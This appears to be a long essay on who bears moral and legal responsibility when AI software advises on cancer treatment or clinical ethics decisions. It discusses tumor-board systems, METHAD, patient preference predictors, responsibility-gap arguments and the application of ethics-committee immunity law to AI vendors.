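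## The digital tumor board and the debate over responsibility gaps

The dispute over a liability shield is about who should pay when AI advice harms a patient. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone deserves the blame. Cancer treatment is a good test of their arguments because cancer doctors were making decisions in groups long before they began using software to help.

A tumor board is a meeting of specialists, such as surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists, who recommend treatment for a patient with cancer. De Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, say that boards concentrate on complex cases that lack clear guidelines or strong evidence. In a "digital tumor board", software also scores the treatment options. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, use one such system for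 breast cancer as their main example, though they concede that it is unclear how it would work in daily practice.

### How the software forms a recommendation

Yang, Fasching and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Clinical Decision Support System with RNN Encoding and Tensor Decoding*, describe an early version, which covered only radiotherapy. It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect the records of 1,245 patients whose breast cancer has spread. Each record contains fixed facts, such as details of the first tumor, and a sequence of later events and treatments.
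2. A neural network condenses each patient's history into a short list of numbers.
3. From these numbers, the model estimates how likely a doctor is to choose each combination of aim (curative or palliative) and method (radiation from outside the body or from a source placed inside it).
4. During training, the researchers compare these estimates with what doctors actually prescribed and adjust the model to match more closely.
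5. For a new patient, the model ranks the options. If the doctor prescribes something outside the top few, an alert asks the doctor to reconsider, to document the reasons in more detail, or both.

The later version that Bleher and Braun discuss also considers surgery and drug treatment, and lists similar past cases.

The score predicts what doctors would do, not what would help the patient. If most doctors operated on patients like this one, surgery will score highly even if those patients did badly. A harmful recommendation may therefore be an accurate prediction of a common mistake. The people who contributed to it include doctors who treated other patients years earlier and did not know that a model would learn from their decisions.

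Newer systems imitate tumor board meetings themselves. *TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate AI agents the roles of radiologist, pathologist and other specialists. Another agent checks their findings for contradictions, and a further component releases, qualifies or withholds the recommendation. De Almeida and colleagues tested several systems on 72 real breast cancer cases, and the best scored 0.594 out of 1. An oncologist who reviewed answers from a leading system found missing recommendations, outdated claims and overconfidence. The scoring relied partly on the decisions of the patients' own doctors, so some of the lost points may reflect reasonable disagreement.

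### Who contributed to the harm

Bleher and Braun imagine a program that recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy for a patient whose health makes surgery risky. The doctor follows the recommendation and the patient suffers serious harm. The doctor may have chosen radiotherapy without the program, or may even have disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the program had always been right before.

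Several people could answer for the harm. The doctor chose the operation. In a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for the department, while the management is responsible for staff and equipment. The patient may be able to sue either of them or the attending doctor. The developer chose the training data, which may have included few patients in such poor health.

Bleher and Braun call this a diffusion of responsibility, meaning that more than one person could plausibly answer for the harm and nobody has settled which of them should. They think a responsibility gap arises when institutions manage diffusion badly. On this view, which is less pessimistic than the original argument, a hospital and a developer could prevent the gap by agreeing in advance on who does what.

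### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, was writing about machines that act without supervision, such as a Mars vehicle that learns which ground is safe to cross. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use, and the manufacturer answers if the machine departs from its specification.
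3. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience. Its manufacturer can't predict what it will do in a particular situation, so the manual can't tell the operator either.
4. For some of the machine's actions, then, nobody has enough control to take responsibility fairly.
5. Society will not give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work. It will therefore have to live with harm for which nobody can justly answer.

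Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes his conclusion sound broader than it is. Product liability does not require fault, so his argument is mainly about blame. He also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and that society spreads their cost through taxes and insurance. He worries that learning machines will add to these cases in areas where people expect someone to answer for the harm.

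The third step also fits some medical programs better than others. A program that keeps learning in the hospital may behave differently next month. Yang and colleagues trained their model on some patients and tested it on others, so they could at least measure how often the finished version went wrong. They still could not tell from its internal numbers why it produced a given result, and Matthias thinks this opacity alone takes some control away from the programmer.

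In one of his examples, a program identifies lung cancer in biopsy images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy person who is told they have cancer suffers a real harm, but the designers made a sensible choice.

Matthias considers having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He dismisses the idea in a footnote, because if every machine could have such an expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". This is plainly wrong about a tumor board, where the hospital has a room full of experts and still uses the software to save time or get another opinion. But Matthias gives a second reason elsewhere: people cannot supervise a machine that has an informational advantage over them. That could apply even when the hospital has plenty of experts.

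### When the machine only advises

A doctor who can refuse a recommendation has control over the treatment, so the fourth step does not seem to apply to advisory software. But the doctor may still lack the understanding that responsibility requires. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives control and understanding as the usual two conditions for moral responsibility, and adds that ignorance is no excuse if it comes from negligence. A doctor who never opened the patient's file cannot plead ignorance of its contents, but one who read it carefully and still had no way to tell that the score was wrong has a much better excuse.

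Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, think doctors will often be in that second position. They quote an IBM consultant on the company's cancer software: "Watson does not make decisions on what a doctor should do." Yet a hospital uses such a program because it can find things that doctors miss. The developer in effect asks the doctor to catch the errors of a system it has promoted as the better judge. Doctors who cannot examine the program's reasoning may be unable to tell a wrong recommendation from a correct one they would not have reached themselves.

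This is persuasive for some errors but not all. A program may receive less information than the clinician at the bedside, as the University of York points out about sepsis. In Bleher and Braun's example, a doctor can see that the patient is in poor health, but the program might not have that information. The same program could also make a mistake about a genetic marker that nobody in the room would catch.

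A narrower version of Matthias's argument therefore still holds. The doctor can stop the treatment but may be unable to recognise the error, while the developer knows roughly how often the program errs but does not know about this patient. Whether this is a responsibility gap depends on whether a single person must have both the control and the knowledge to be responsible.

### The comparison with drugs

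In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) deny that there is a responsibility gap, because "mere uncertainty is no barrier to the allocation of responsibility". Doctors never know for certain whether a cancer will respond to a drug. If it doesn't, people ask whether prescribing the drug was reasonable given what the doctor knew, and they can ask the same about relying on a program. The designer answers for the program's design and performance, the hospital and the doctor share responsibility for using it, and the doctor answers for acting on its output.

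Sometimes each of them will act properly and the patient will still be harmed. Sparrow and Hatherley compare this to an allergic reaction that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. It is bad luck, and calling it a gap suggests that a wrongdoer is missing. They think a true gap would require a machine with something like moral agency, and they don't expect one soon.

Sparrow and Hatherley's real disagreement with Matthias is about statistics. He writes that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help decide who is responsible. Their position seems stronger, because a surgeon who knows that an operation kills 3% of patients can be responsible for recommending it to someone who didn't need it, even if the surgeon could not know who would die.

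The comparison with drugs has limits. Unlike a drug, a treatment program influences the judgment doctors use to decide whether to rely on it. Drug companies also normally test whether patients get better, but a model that has learned to predict doctors' choices can pass its tests without anyone checking this. In de Almeida and colleagues' tests, performance varied with the stage of the cancer and the kind of treatment, so a good average is a poor guide to how well the model will perform for a particular patient.

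Sparrow and Hatherley also expect that doctors will eventually have a duty to defer to machines that get better results. Doctors would then bear very little responsibility for acting on the output, since following it would nearly always be reasonable. Most of the responsibility would move to whoever designed, tested and bought the program.

Smith and her co-authors reach a similar conclusion about developers today. In their view, people are responsible for consequences they voluntarily caused and could reasonably have foreseen. Nobody forces a company to sell medical software. The company may not know which outputs will be wrong, but it knows that some will be and that some doctors will accept them. Smith and her co-authors call the outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable". Doctors are often less free than the company, because an official body may have endorsed the program, the hospital may have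 paid for it, and their insurers and patients may expect them to use it.

Smith and her co-authors give the example of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. No hospital used the model. If one had, a busy doctor might have sent an asthmatic patient home on its advice. The doctor should have known better, but so should a developer who had looked at why the patients in the data survived. Smith and her co-authors think a warning to double-check the output would not transfer all of the developer's responsibility to the doctor.

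Matthias partly concedes the point in another footnote, where he allows that an elevator company might be responsible for selling its product without properly advertising the dangers. He treats this as a separate matter, but it is a large part of the question of responsibility for advisory software, because a human being decided to sell the program with a fair idea of the risks.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

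A responsibility gap leaves the patient with nobody to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries about the opposite result, in which everyone blames the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

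Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to understand what was happening. Many American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the tubes and begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had to take over only in emergencies, and years of automated flying had given them little practice at it.

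American aviation rules make the pilot "the final authority" over the aircraft, much as a licence leaves the final decision to a doctor. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. After that, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail. A program that has displayed its advice to a doctor is similarly protected from blame. Elish is writing about public perceptions, not legal liability, but mock jurors took a harsher view of radiologists who overruled a correct AI, which suggests that some of this blame would reach a courtroom.

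Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its screen indicated that no dose had been delivered, so the technician gave another. Investigators traced the error to the software, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish explains that the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who reported pain. Sparrow and Hatherley cite the same accidents as a case of trusting a machine too much, because operators disregarded troubling signs in their patients. Both accounts rely on much the same evidence, and whether one blames the technicians depends on how much attention one thinks a person should pay to a patient when the screen shows no problem. Doctors who follow a program's advice will face similar arguments.

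Smith and her co-authors give two reasons why it matters whom people blame, even though hospitals often pay the damages for doctors they employ. The first is that being sued still harms a doctor personally and professionally. The second, which matters more to patients, is that a company that never answers for errors has little reason to make its product safer than profit requires.

### A vote for something nobody wanted

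Groups can lose track of who is responsible even when no software is involved. Suppose a board of three will recommend surgery only if the surgeon can remove the tumor, the patient is fit for an operation, and surgery would help more than radiotherapy. The members decide each question by majority vote.

| | Can the surgeon remove it? | Is the patient fit? | Is surgery better than radiotherapy? | Own conclusion |
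|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Yes | Yes | No | No surgery |
| Oncologist | Yes | No | Yes | No surgery |
| Radiologist | No | Yes | Yes | No surgery |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Surgery** |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the board recommends an operation that all three members oppose. If the patient dies, each of them can truthfully say they thought surgery was wrong. Any one of them could have blocked it, but only by dishonestly changing a "yes" to a "no".

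Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a result by Braham and van Hees about groups that vote this way. Such a group can avoid both responsibility gaps and "fragmentation" (roughly, different people answering for different parts of the result) only if one member determines the outcome alone. This helps explain the appeal of final-decision clauses, which close the gap on paper by naming one doctor as the decision-maker. If that doctor does not really decide, the clause also creates a moral crumple zone.

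Jiang and Naumov prefer to look for whoever is responsible for the gap itself. They imagine two factories beside a river, each with enough waste to kill the fish. The first dumps its waste, and then the second does too. The second could not have saved the fish, because they were already doomed. The first could not have guaranteed their safety either, because the second might have dumped anyway. But if the first had held back, the fish's fate would have depended on the second alone, which would then have been clearly responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov therefore hold the first factory responsible for there being nobody directly responsible. They prove that when people act one after another, once each, someone is always responsible at some level, whether for the outcome or for a gap in responsibility.

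By the same reasoning, whoever set the board's voting rules could be responsible for the unwanted operation, because a final vote on the treatment itself would have stopped it. An important limitation in medicine is that the proof is based only on what people had the power to prevent, so someone who had no idea what was about to happen could count as responsible.

Ethics committees faced this problem long before AI. A committee might vote separately on a patient's prognosis, pain and wishes, and arrive at a recommendation that no member would have made alone. In practice, members who talk to each other would usually notice that they all opposed it. They could reject the treatment in a final vote, but they would struggle to explain to the family why they did so after accepting every argument for it. Even when members agree, each can say that their own vote made no difference. The *Quinlan*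 court saw this spreading of responsibility as an advantage.

Software can create a further problem by turning several opinions into one. If three doctors each misjudge one case in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 2.8% of cases. If all three first look at the same score and follow it, and the score is also wrong in one case in ten, the majority will be wrong in 10% of cases, though the minutes will still record three doctors in agreement. Real doctors would fall between these figures, since colleagues with similar training tend to share mistakes even without software.

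### Who should foresee deference

Matthias's responsibility gap depends on harm that nobody could predict, but automation bias makes some of the harm predictable. If a company sells a program to thousands of doctors without checking how many of them follow its wrong advice, the company's ignorance begins to resemble negligence.

The developer is the natural first candidate for responsibility, because it decides what doctors see and can test how they use the program before selling it. For instance, the alert that Yang and colleagues proposed makes departing from the ranking more work than following it. That will catch some careless prescriptions, but it also puts pressure on the doctor to follow the ranking when the usual treatment is wrong for an unusual patient, such as the one who was too ill for surgery. A developer who adds such an alert should expect this effect.

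Hospitals know how long doctors have for each case and can check how often anyone rejects the program's advice. The individual doctor may not notice the bias, so is a poor main safeguard against it.

But if everyone can foresee the problem, each may leave it to the others. Bleher and Braun compare this to bystanders at an emergency, none of whom feels responsible enough to help. Smith and her co-authors propose that developers, clinicians and hospitals agree on how to share responsibility before using a program, and perhaps pay into a common fund for injured patients. Because the exact shares would depend on a review of each incident, patients could wait a long time unless the fund paid first. An agreement between the three parties would also not necessarily reflect patients' interests. Bleher and Braun want patients to help design these systems and to have somewhere to take complaints, but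 they admit that their account does not determine who should be legally responsible.

Predictable deference does not excuse every doctor. The doctor who privately thought surgery was too dangerous, but went along because the program had always been right, met both of Matthias's conditions for responsibility and should answer for saying nothing. A good record is a reason to trust a program, but it is weaker evidence about a patient whose frailty the program may not have taken into account. A colleague who had six minutes to look for warning signs and saw none is much less responsible than the people who set that limit.

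## AI advice on ethical questions and whether committee law transfers

Tumor boards mostly consider which treatment is likely to work. Ethics committees also judge whether a treatment is worth its burdens and what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and researchers have started to build software for both questions. If hospitals used such software in place of a committee, its makers would probably want the legal protection that committee members have. Most of the reasons for that protection apply poorly to a software company, though some apply to the doctors who ask the software for advice.

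### METHAD and its 69 cases

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, describe the closest thing so far to an automated ethics committee. Their program, METHAD, advises on whether doctors should give or continue a treatment. They built it around three principles that many medical ethicists use: beneficence (helping the patient), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for the patient's autonomy. They left out a fourth, justice, because there is no agreement on how to share out medical resources fairly. METHAD works as follows:

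1. The user enters 20 facts about the case. These include how the treatment might affect the length and quality of the patient's life, how likely each effect is, whether the patient can decide, how well any advance directive fits the situation, and how well the patient's representative knows their wishes.
2. The facts feed into a small network of 21 points, some of which stand for the three principles. Each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one point affects another.
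3. The program passes values through the network repeatedly until they settle.
4. The last point gives a score between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favor).

To set the weights, the researchers collected 69 cases from books on medical ethics. Many of the books suggested a solution. Where they didn't, the team's own ethicists chose the decision they thought a committee would most likely reach. A training program then started with random sets of weights, kept those whose scores came closest to these answers, and combined and altered them over many rounds. Like the tumor board software, METHAD therefore predicts what professionals would recommend. If committees tend to side with doctors, a more accurate METHAD would also produce recommendations that tend to favor doctors.

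The researchers trained the program on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as approval, the program agreed with the expected answer in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. It agreed in only 60% of test cases about futile treatment, the kind of dispute in *Alexander*, but that figure is very uncertain because there were just nine futility cases in all.

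More worryingly, when competent patients refused a treatment that would greatly benefit them, as some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood, an early version scored treatment against their will 0.3 to 0.6 too high. It had learned from other cases that a large benefit with few side effects usually justifies treatment. After the researchers added more examples in which the patient's choice was decisive, agreement in the test cases on refusal reached 92%.

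No hospital appears to use METHAD. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, Meier said that the team had not intended to make a product for clinics. He also asked who would be legally responsible for such a program's decisions, the programmers who trained it or the hospital staff who used it.

### Predicting what a patient would want

When patients can't decide for themselves, their relatives usually try to choose what the patient would have chosen. They are wrong in roughly a third of cases, according to a review cited in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" to help. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about imaginary medical situations and record their age, religion, education and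 other characteristics. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

Critics object that a decision about one patient should depend on that patient's own values, not on what people of the same age or race tend to want. The Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is meant to address this objection by using a language model trained further on material by or about the patient. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend the idea but acknowledge that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

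Other researchers have tested simpler predictors. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports three models that used data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants to predict whether each person would want CPR if their heart stopped. The best was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The models' accuracy should be judged against the share of participants who wanted CPR, because always guessing the more common answer would also be right fairly often.

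Nobody can fully check such a prediction for a real patient. A patient who dies without CPR can't be asked, and one who recovers may have changed their mind. Earp and his co-authors accept this and point out that relatives' guesses have the same problem. They report a suggestion that would partly avoid it, in which the program drafts an advance directive while the patient is still well, and the patient corrects and approves it. A doctor who later followed the document would be relying on the patient's own decision.

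A predictor would not have settled the *Alexander* dispute, because the patient's wishes were already on record and her doctors objected that CPR would not work.

### Asking a chatbot

Clinicians can already describe an ethical dilemma to a general chatbot. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) reports that the ethicist Craig Klugman tried this with Google's Gemini. Gemini became less certain as he added detail, and it recommended a human ethics consultation every time.

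Newer chatbots will give a definite answer if the user insists. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 dilemmas, three times each, and required a yes or no. They got a usable answer in 897 of 900 attempts. Any two models agreed 79% of the time on average. Most models rarely changed their answers, although one gave the same answer all three times in only 85% of cases. The researchers set no correct answers, so the results measure consistency, not quality. The typical scenario was only 18 words long, which leaves out nearly everything a committee would discuss.

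Nobody appears to have counted how many clinicians ask chatbots for ethical advice. *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology* reports that 17.1% of surveyed specialists in gynecologic cancers had used ChatGPT to prepare for tumor boards or help with clinical decisions. Some of those decisions must have raised ethical questions. Arnett reports that some American health systems have built their own secure chatbots for staff, and that the safety organization ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026.

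### Treatment relationships, free choice and volunteers

The California court's first reason for finding no duty in *Alexander* was that the committee's doctors had not treated the patient or directly advised her. Software that scores a case for a doctor doesn't treat or directly advise the patient either, but this does little to protect the company that makes it, because the court's test determines when a doctor owes a patient a professional duty. A ventilator manufacturer doesn't treat patients either, and they can still sue if the ventilator is defective.

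Some designs would undermine even the literal argument, because the software comes close to advising the patient directly. Meier and colleagues made METHAD's screens simple enough for laypeople so that staff could fill them in with the patient. A preference predictor might give its answer to a relative deciding for the patient.

The second reason, that the treating doctors could reject the advice, may apply better to AI than to committees. Klugman told Kusterbeck that it is "probably easier to ignore an algorithm" than a person who has written in the patient's chart. In *Alexander*, that person was the hospital's chief of staff. A doctor who asks a chatbot in private can ignore its answer and tell nobody. But this freedom would shrink if the hospital automatically added METHAD's score to the chart, or required doctors to explain why they departed from it. The experiments on moral advice also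 suggest that a chatbot may sway doctors without their noticing.

The court also worried that lawsuits would discourage doctors from volunteering. A company that sells software is not a volunteer, and it can buy insurance and include the cost in its price. This concern applies better to a university team that gives away an ethics program. It applies fully to committee members who use a program in their work, because they are still volunteers.

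A vendor could reply that patients would lose a benefit if liability kept its product off the market. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* notes that even a small ethics service has to recruit, fund and manage specialists, which makes licensing a program attractive. Klugman expects software to replace ethicists mainly at smaller hospitals that have no full-time ethicist. Their only alternative to imperfect software might be no ethics advice at all. But those hospitals are also the least able to notice when the software is wrong, so their patients need a remedy more than most patients do.

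### Good faith

Maryland, New York and California all make their immunities depend on good faith. A court can ask whether committee members honestly tried to help a patient. Software has no intentions, so the court would have to ask about the people who made, sold or used it. If a company knew that its program agreed with ethicists in 60% of futility cases but advertised only the overall figure of 75%, a jury might well doubt the company's good faith, even if every programmer meant well.

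California's section 4740 protects health care providers and institutions, and the California Court of Appeal read "provider" to mean an individual. A software company therefore seems not to be covered, but a doctor or hospital that used the software could still be.

A vendor has a better argument for immunity under other statutes. New York's immunity extends to a committee's consultants, and Maryland's extends to people who help a hospital set up a committee. A company whose employees trained the committee and explained the program's scores might claim to be covered. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim, and it would be weak for a company that only licensed the software.

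### Several disciplines and a hearing for the family

The *Quinlan* court valued committees partly because they bring together people with different training. A single AI model does not reproduce that diversity. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 physicians the same 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. But in 82% of cases, a typical model asked repeatedly gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. When a model's answers did vary, the variation had little to do with how divided the physicians were.

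Most of the models had priorities within the range that the researchers found among physicians, so a typical model resembled one fairly ordinary doctor. The difficulty comes from using the same one everywhere. Suppose doctors split 60 to 40 on whether to continue a certain treatment. Among 1,000 such patients with different doctors, about 400 would receive the minority's advice. If every hospital used the same model, all 1,000 could receive the same advice. That would be fairer in one sense, since similar patients would get similar answers, but families who shared the minority's values would have a harder time finding anyone to support them. (The physicians answered separately, so the experiment doesn't show what a committee would have decided after a discussion.)

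A hospital could compare answers from several models, which would reveal some disagreements, but the models would all receive the same typed description. The ethicist Benjamin Krohmal told Kusterbeck that talking to patients, relatives and staff very often resolves disagreements that seemed fixed, or turns up facts that change the question. In a dispute like *Alexander*, a doctor who already opposed CPR would probably write the description.

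This reason for protecting committees does not apply to a chatbot that is given only one side's account, but design could partly fix the problem. METHAD's form at least requires the user to record what the patient wanted and how much risk they would accept. A hospital could also show the family the completed form and let them correct it before anyone sees a score. The all-doctor committee in *Alexander* did not do much better, since nothing in the court's account suggests that it heard from the patient's son before making its recommendations.

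### Confidential deliberation and immunity for those who follow

Committees keep their discussions confidential so that members will speak frankly. That reason does not apply to software, and its inputs and outputs may be the only evidence of what went wrong. A company might have a separate, commercial reason to keep its method secret.

People who ask an AI for ethical advice might need some protection, because a doctor who knows that a lawyer may later read the exchange may not write, "I think this family is in denial, am I being unfair to them?" California shields hospital peer-review records from much of the evidence-gathering in lawsuits. In the California Supreme Court case *Fox v. Kramer*, a state agency cited that law to oppose a subpoena for a doctor whose conclusions relied on such records. If a committee used a hospital's own chatbot while reviewing a case, the hospital could argue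 that the exchange was part of the committee's confidential work. A doctor who used a personal account would have a much weaker argument. Krohmal warns that OpenAI saves users' prompts, so entering a patient's details means sharing them with an outside company.

Immunity for doctors who follow advice is the hardest protection to extend to AI advice, because the Texas statute requires review by an ethics or medical committee and an AI program is not a committee.

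A committee could, however, run the case through a program and adopt its answer without real discussion. If the committee gave the required notices and held the meeting, the doctor might still receive immunity, because a Texas court would mainly check the procedure. This is an inference, but it seems a more realistic danger than a court treating software as a committee. A legislature could prevent it by requiring members to give their own reasons.

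The best argument for borrowing from committee law is that it would protect doctors who ask for advice. Doctors who feel unsure should seek a second view, and software can supply one at three in the morning, when no committee can meet. Some would stop asking if it gave them a new way to lose a lawsuit, which is a good reason to let juries treat an honest, well-informed question as evidence of care. This reason doesn't justify freeing the software company from responsibility for its answer, since doctors can ask just as easily when the company is liable.

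### Product, colleague, book or employee

If committee law doesn't fit, courts will look for another analogy for an ethics program. Product liability is the obvious choice for licensed software, but defects are hard to define in ethical advice. When half of physicians would continue treatment and half would stop, a program that recommends stopping is not plainly defective. A program that advised overriding a competent adult's refusal of treatment, as early versions of METHAD sometimes did, would be more clearly wrong, because the law already gives competent adults the right to refuse. A family could also complain that the program ignored a fact they had entered, or that the vendor had not disclosed how badly the program performed in cases like theirs.

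The program might instead resemble a consulting colleague. This comparison would help the vendor in California but could hurt it in Arizona, where a doctor can owe a duty because a colleague relies on their superior knowledge. An ethics program would rarely have better knowledge of the patient than the doctor, but a vendor that advertised better moral judgment would invite comparison to a colleague with superior knowledge.

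When a doctor asks a chatbot a general question, such as what the law says about advance directives, the chatbot is much like a reference book, and courts have been reluctant to treat information as a defective product. The comparison is much weaker when the doctor describes a particular patient and receives a recommendation for that patient.

Treating the software as the hospital's employee would be simplest for the family, because employers generally pay for their employees' negligence. Existing law does not quite allow this, because software is not a legal person and cannot itself be negligent. A family could achieve part of the same result by claiming that the hospital chose the program carelessly. Patients already bring similar claims over how hospitals choose doctors. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, describes a 2026 California case in which a disabled patient's conservators challenged the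 way a hospital had approved its surgeons. The three European bioethics councils' proposal, under which the hospital pays by default, would reach nearly the same result as the employee model without treating software as a legal person.

I think the product model suits licensed software best, combined with a duty on the hospital to choose and use that software carefully. For general chatbots, the answer depends more on how specific the advice was.

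### One dispute and three advisers

The Alexanders' negligence claims would have failed on causation regardless of who advised the doctors, because the patient was dying. Changing one fact helps show what difference the adviser makes. Suppose a recent scan showed that her cancer was responding to treatment, and CPR would probably have given her several more months. The adviser recommends against CPR without properly considering the scan, her doctor agrees, she dies, and her family sues in California.

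| | Volunteer committee | Licensed ethics software | Chatbot that the doctor consults privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim against the adviser** | Malpractice by the members | Defective design, failure to warn or negligence by the vendor | The same claims against the chatbot's maker |
| **Adviser's main defense** | No duty of care, as in *Alexander* | The doctor decided, or entered the wrong facts; ethical advice is not a product | The terms of use, and the doctor's failure to mention the scan |
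| **Claim against the doctor, and defense** | Malpractice; several colleagues agreed | Malpractice; the hospital supplied the program | Malpractice; the decision was reasonable whatever the chatbot said |
| **Claim against the hospital, and defense** | Responsibility for the doctor's negligence; the doctor was independent | Also careless choice or use of the software; it tested the program properly | Responsibility for the doctor, or lack of a policy on chatbots; it did not know |
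| **Likely record** | A note in the chart and the members' testimony | The facts entered, the score and the version, if anyone kept them | A chat history on the doctor's account, and possibly nothing in the chart |
| **How settled the law is** | An appeal court has decided the members' duty | Mostly inference | Mostly inference |

When the advice comes from the committee, the family can realistically sue only the doctor and the hospital. The doctor will point to the colleagues who agreed, although a jury may wonder why none of them looked at the scan. Section 4740 might not help, because missing an important scan could fall below accepted standards.

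With the licensed software, much depends on where the mistake happened. If the doctor typed in an old prognosis, the vendor will say that its program worked correctly on bad information. If the doctor entered the current one and the program still scored CPR at 0.2, the family has a much better claim that the design was defective. The vendor would no doubt cite a clause that left the decision to the doctor. But by the reasoning in *Sampson*, such a clause gives little protection against mistakes in the vendor's own share of the work, and a vendor that sells ethical scores has taken on weighing the facts. California's AB 316 would also stop the vendor from arguing that the AI had caused the harm autonomously.

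The family's expert would need a record of the version of the program that produced the score, because the program may change with each update. A hospital can require the vendor by contract to keep that version, but the family is not a party to the contract.

If the doctor consulted the private chatbot, the family may never find out. Their lawyer could ask for the chat history but would first have to suspect that it existed. The doctor has little reason to mention it, since it could reveal a careless summary of the case and a breach of the patient's privacy. The family might therefore never sue the company, even though it could afford to pay. If they did sue, the company could fairly say that it never learned about the scan, although the family might answer that the chatbot should have asked for recent results before advising on whether a patient should live.

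If the adviser had recommended CPR and the doctor had refused, a committee's note or a software score in the chart would become evidence against the doctor, just as a correct AI finding counted against the radiologists in the mock trials. The private chat would become evidence only if somebody found it. A doctor worried about lawsuits thus has a reason to prefer the private chatbot, which leaves the least evidence, even though it has never met the family. Hospitals could reduce this temptation by providing their own chatbot and keeping its records, but some doctors would then go back to using their phones.
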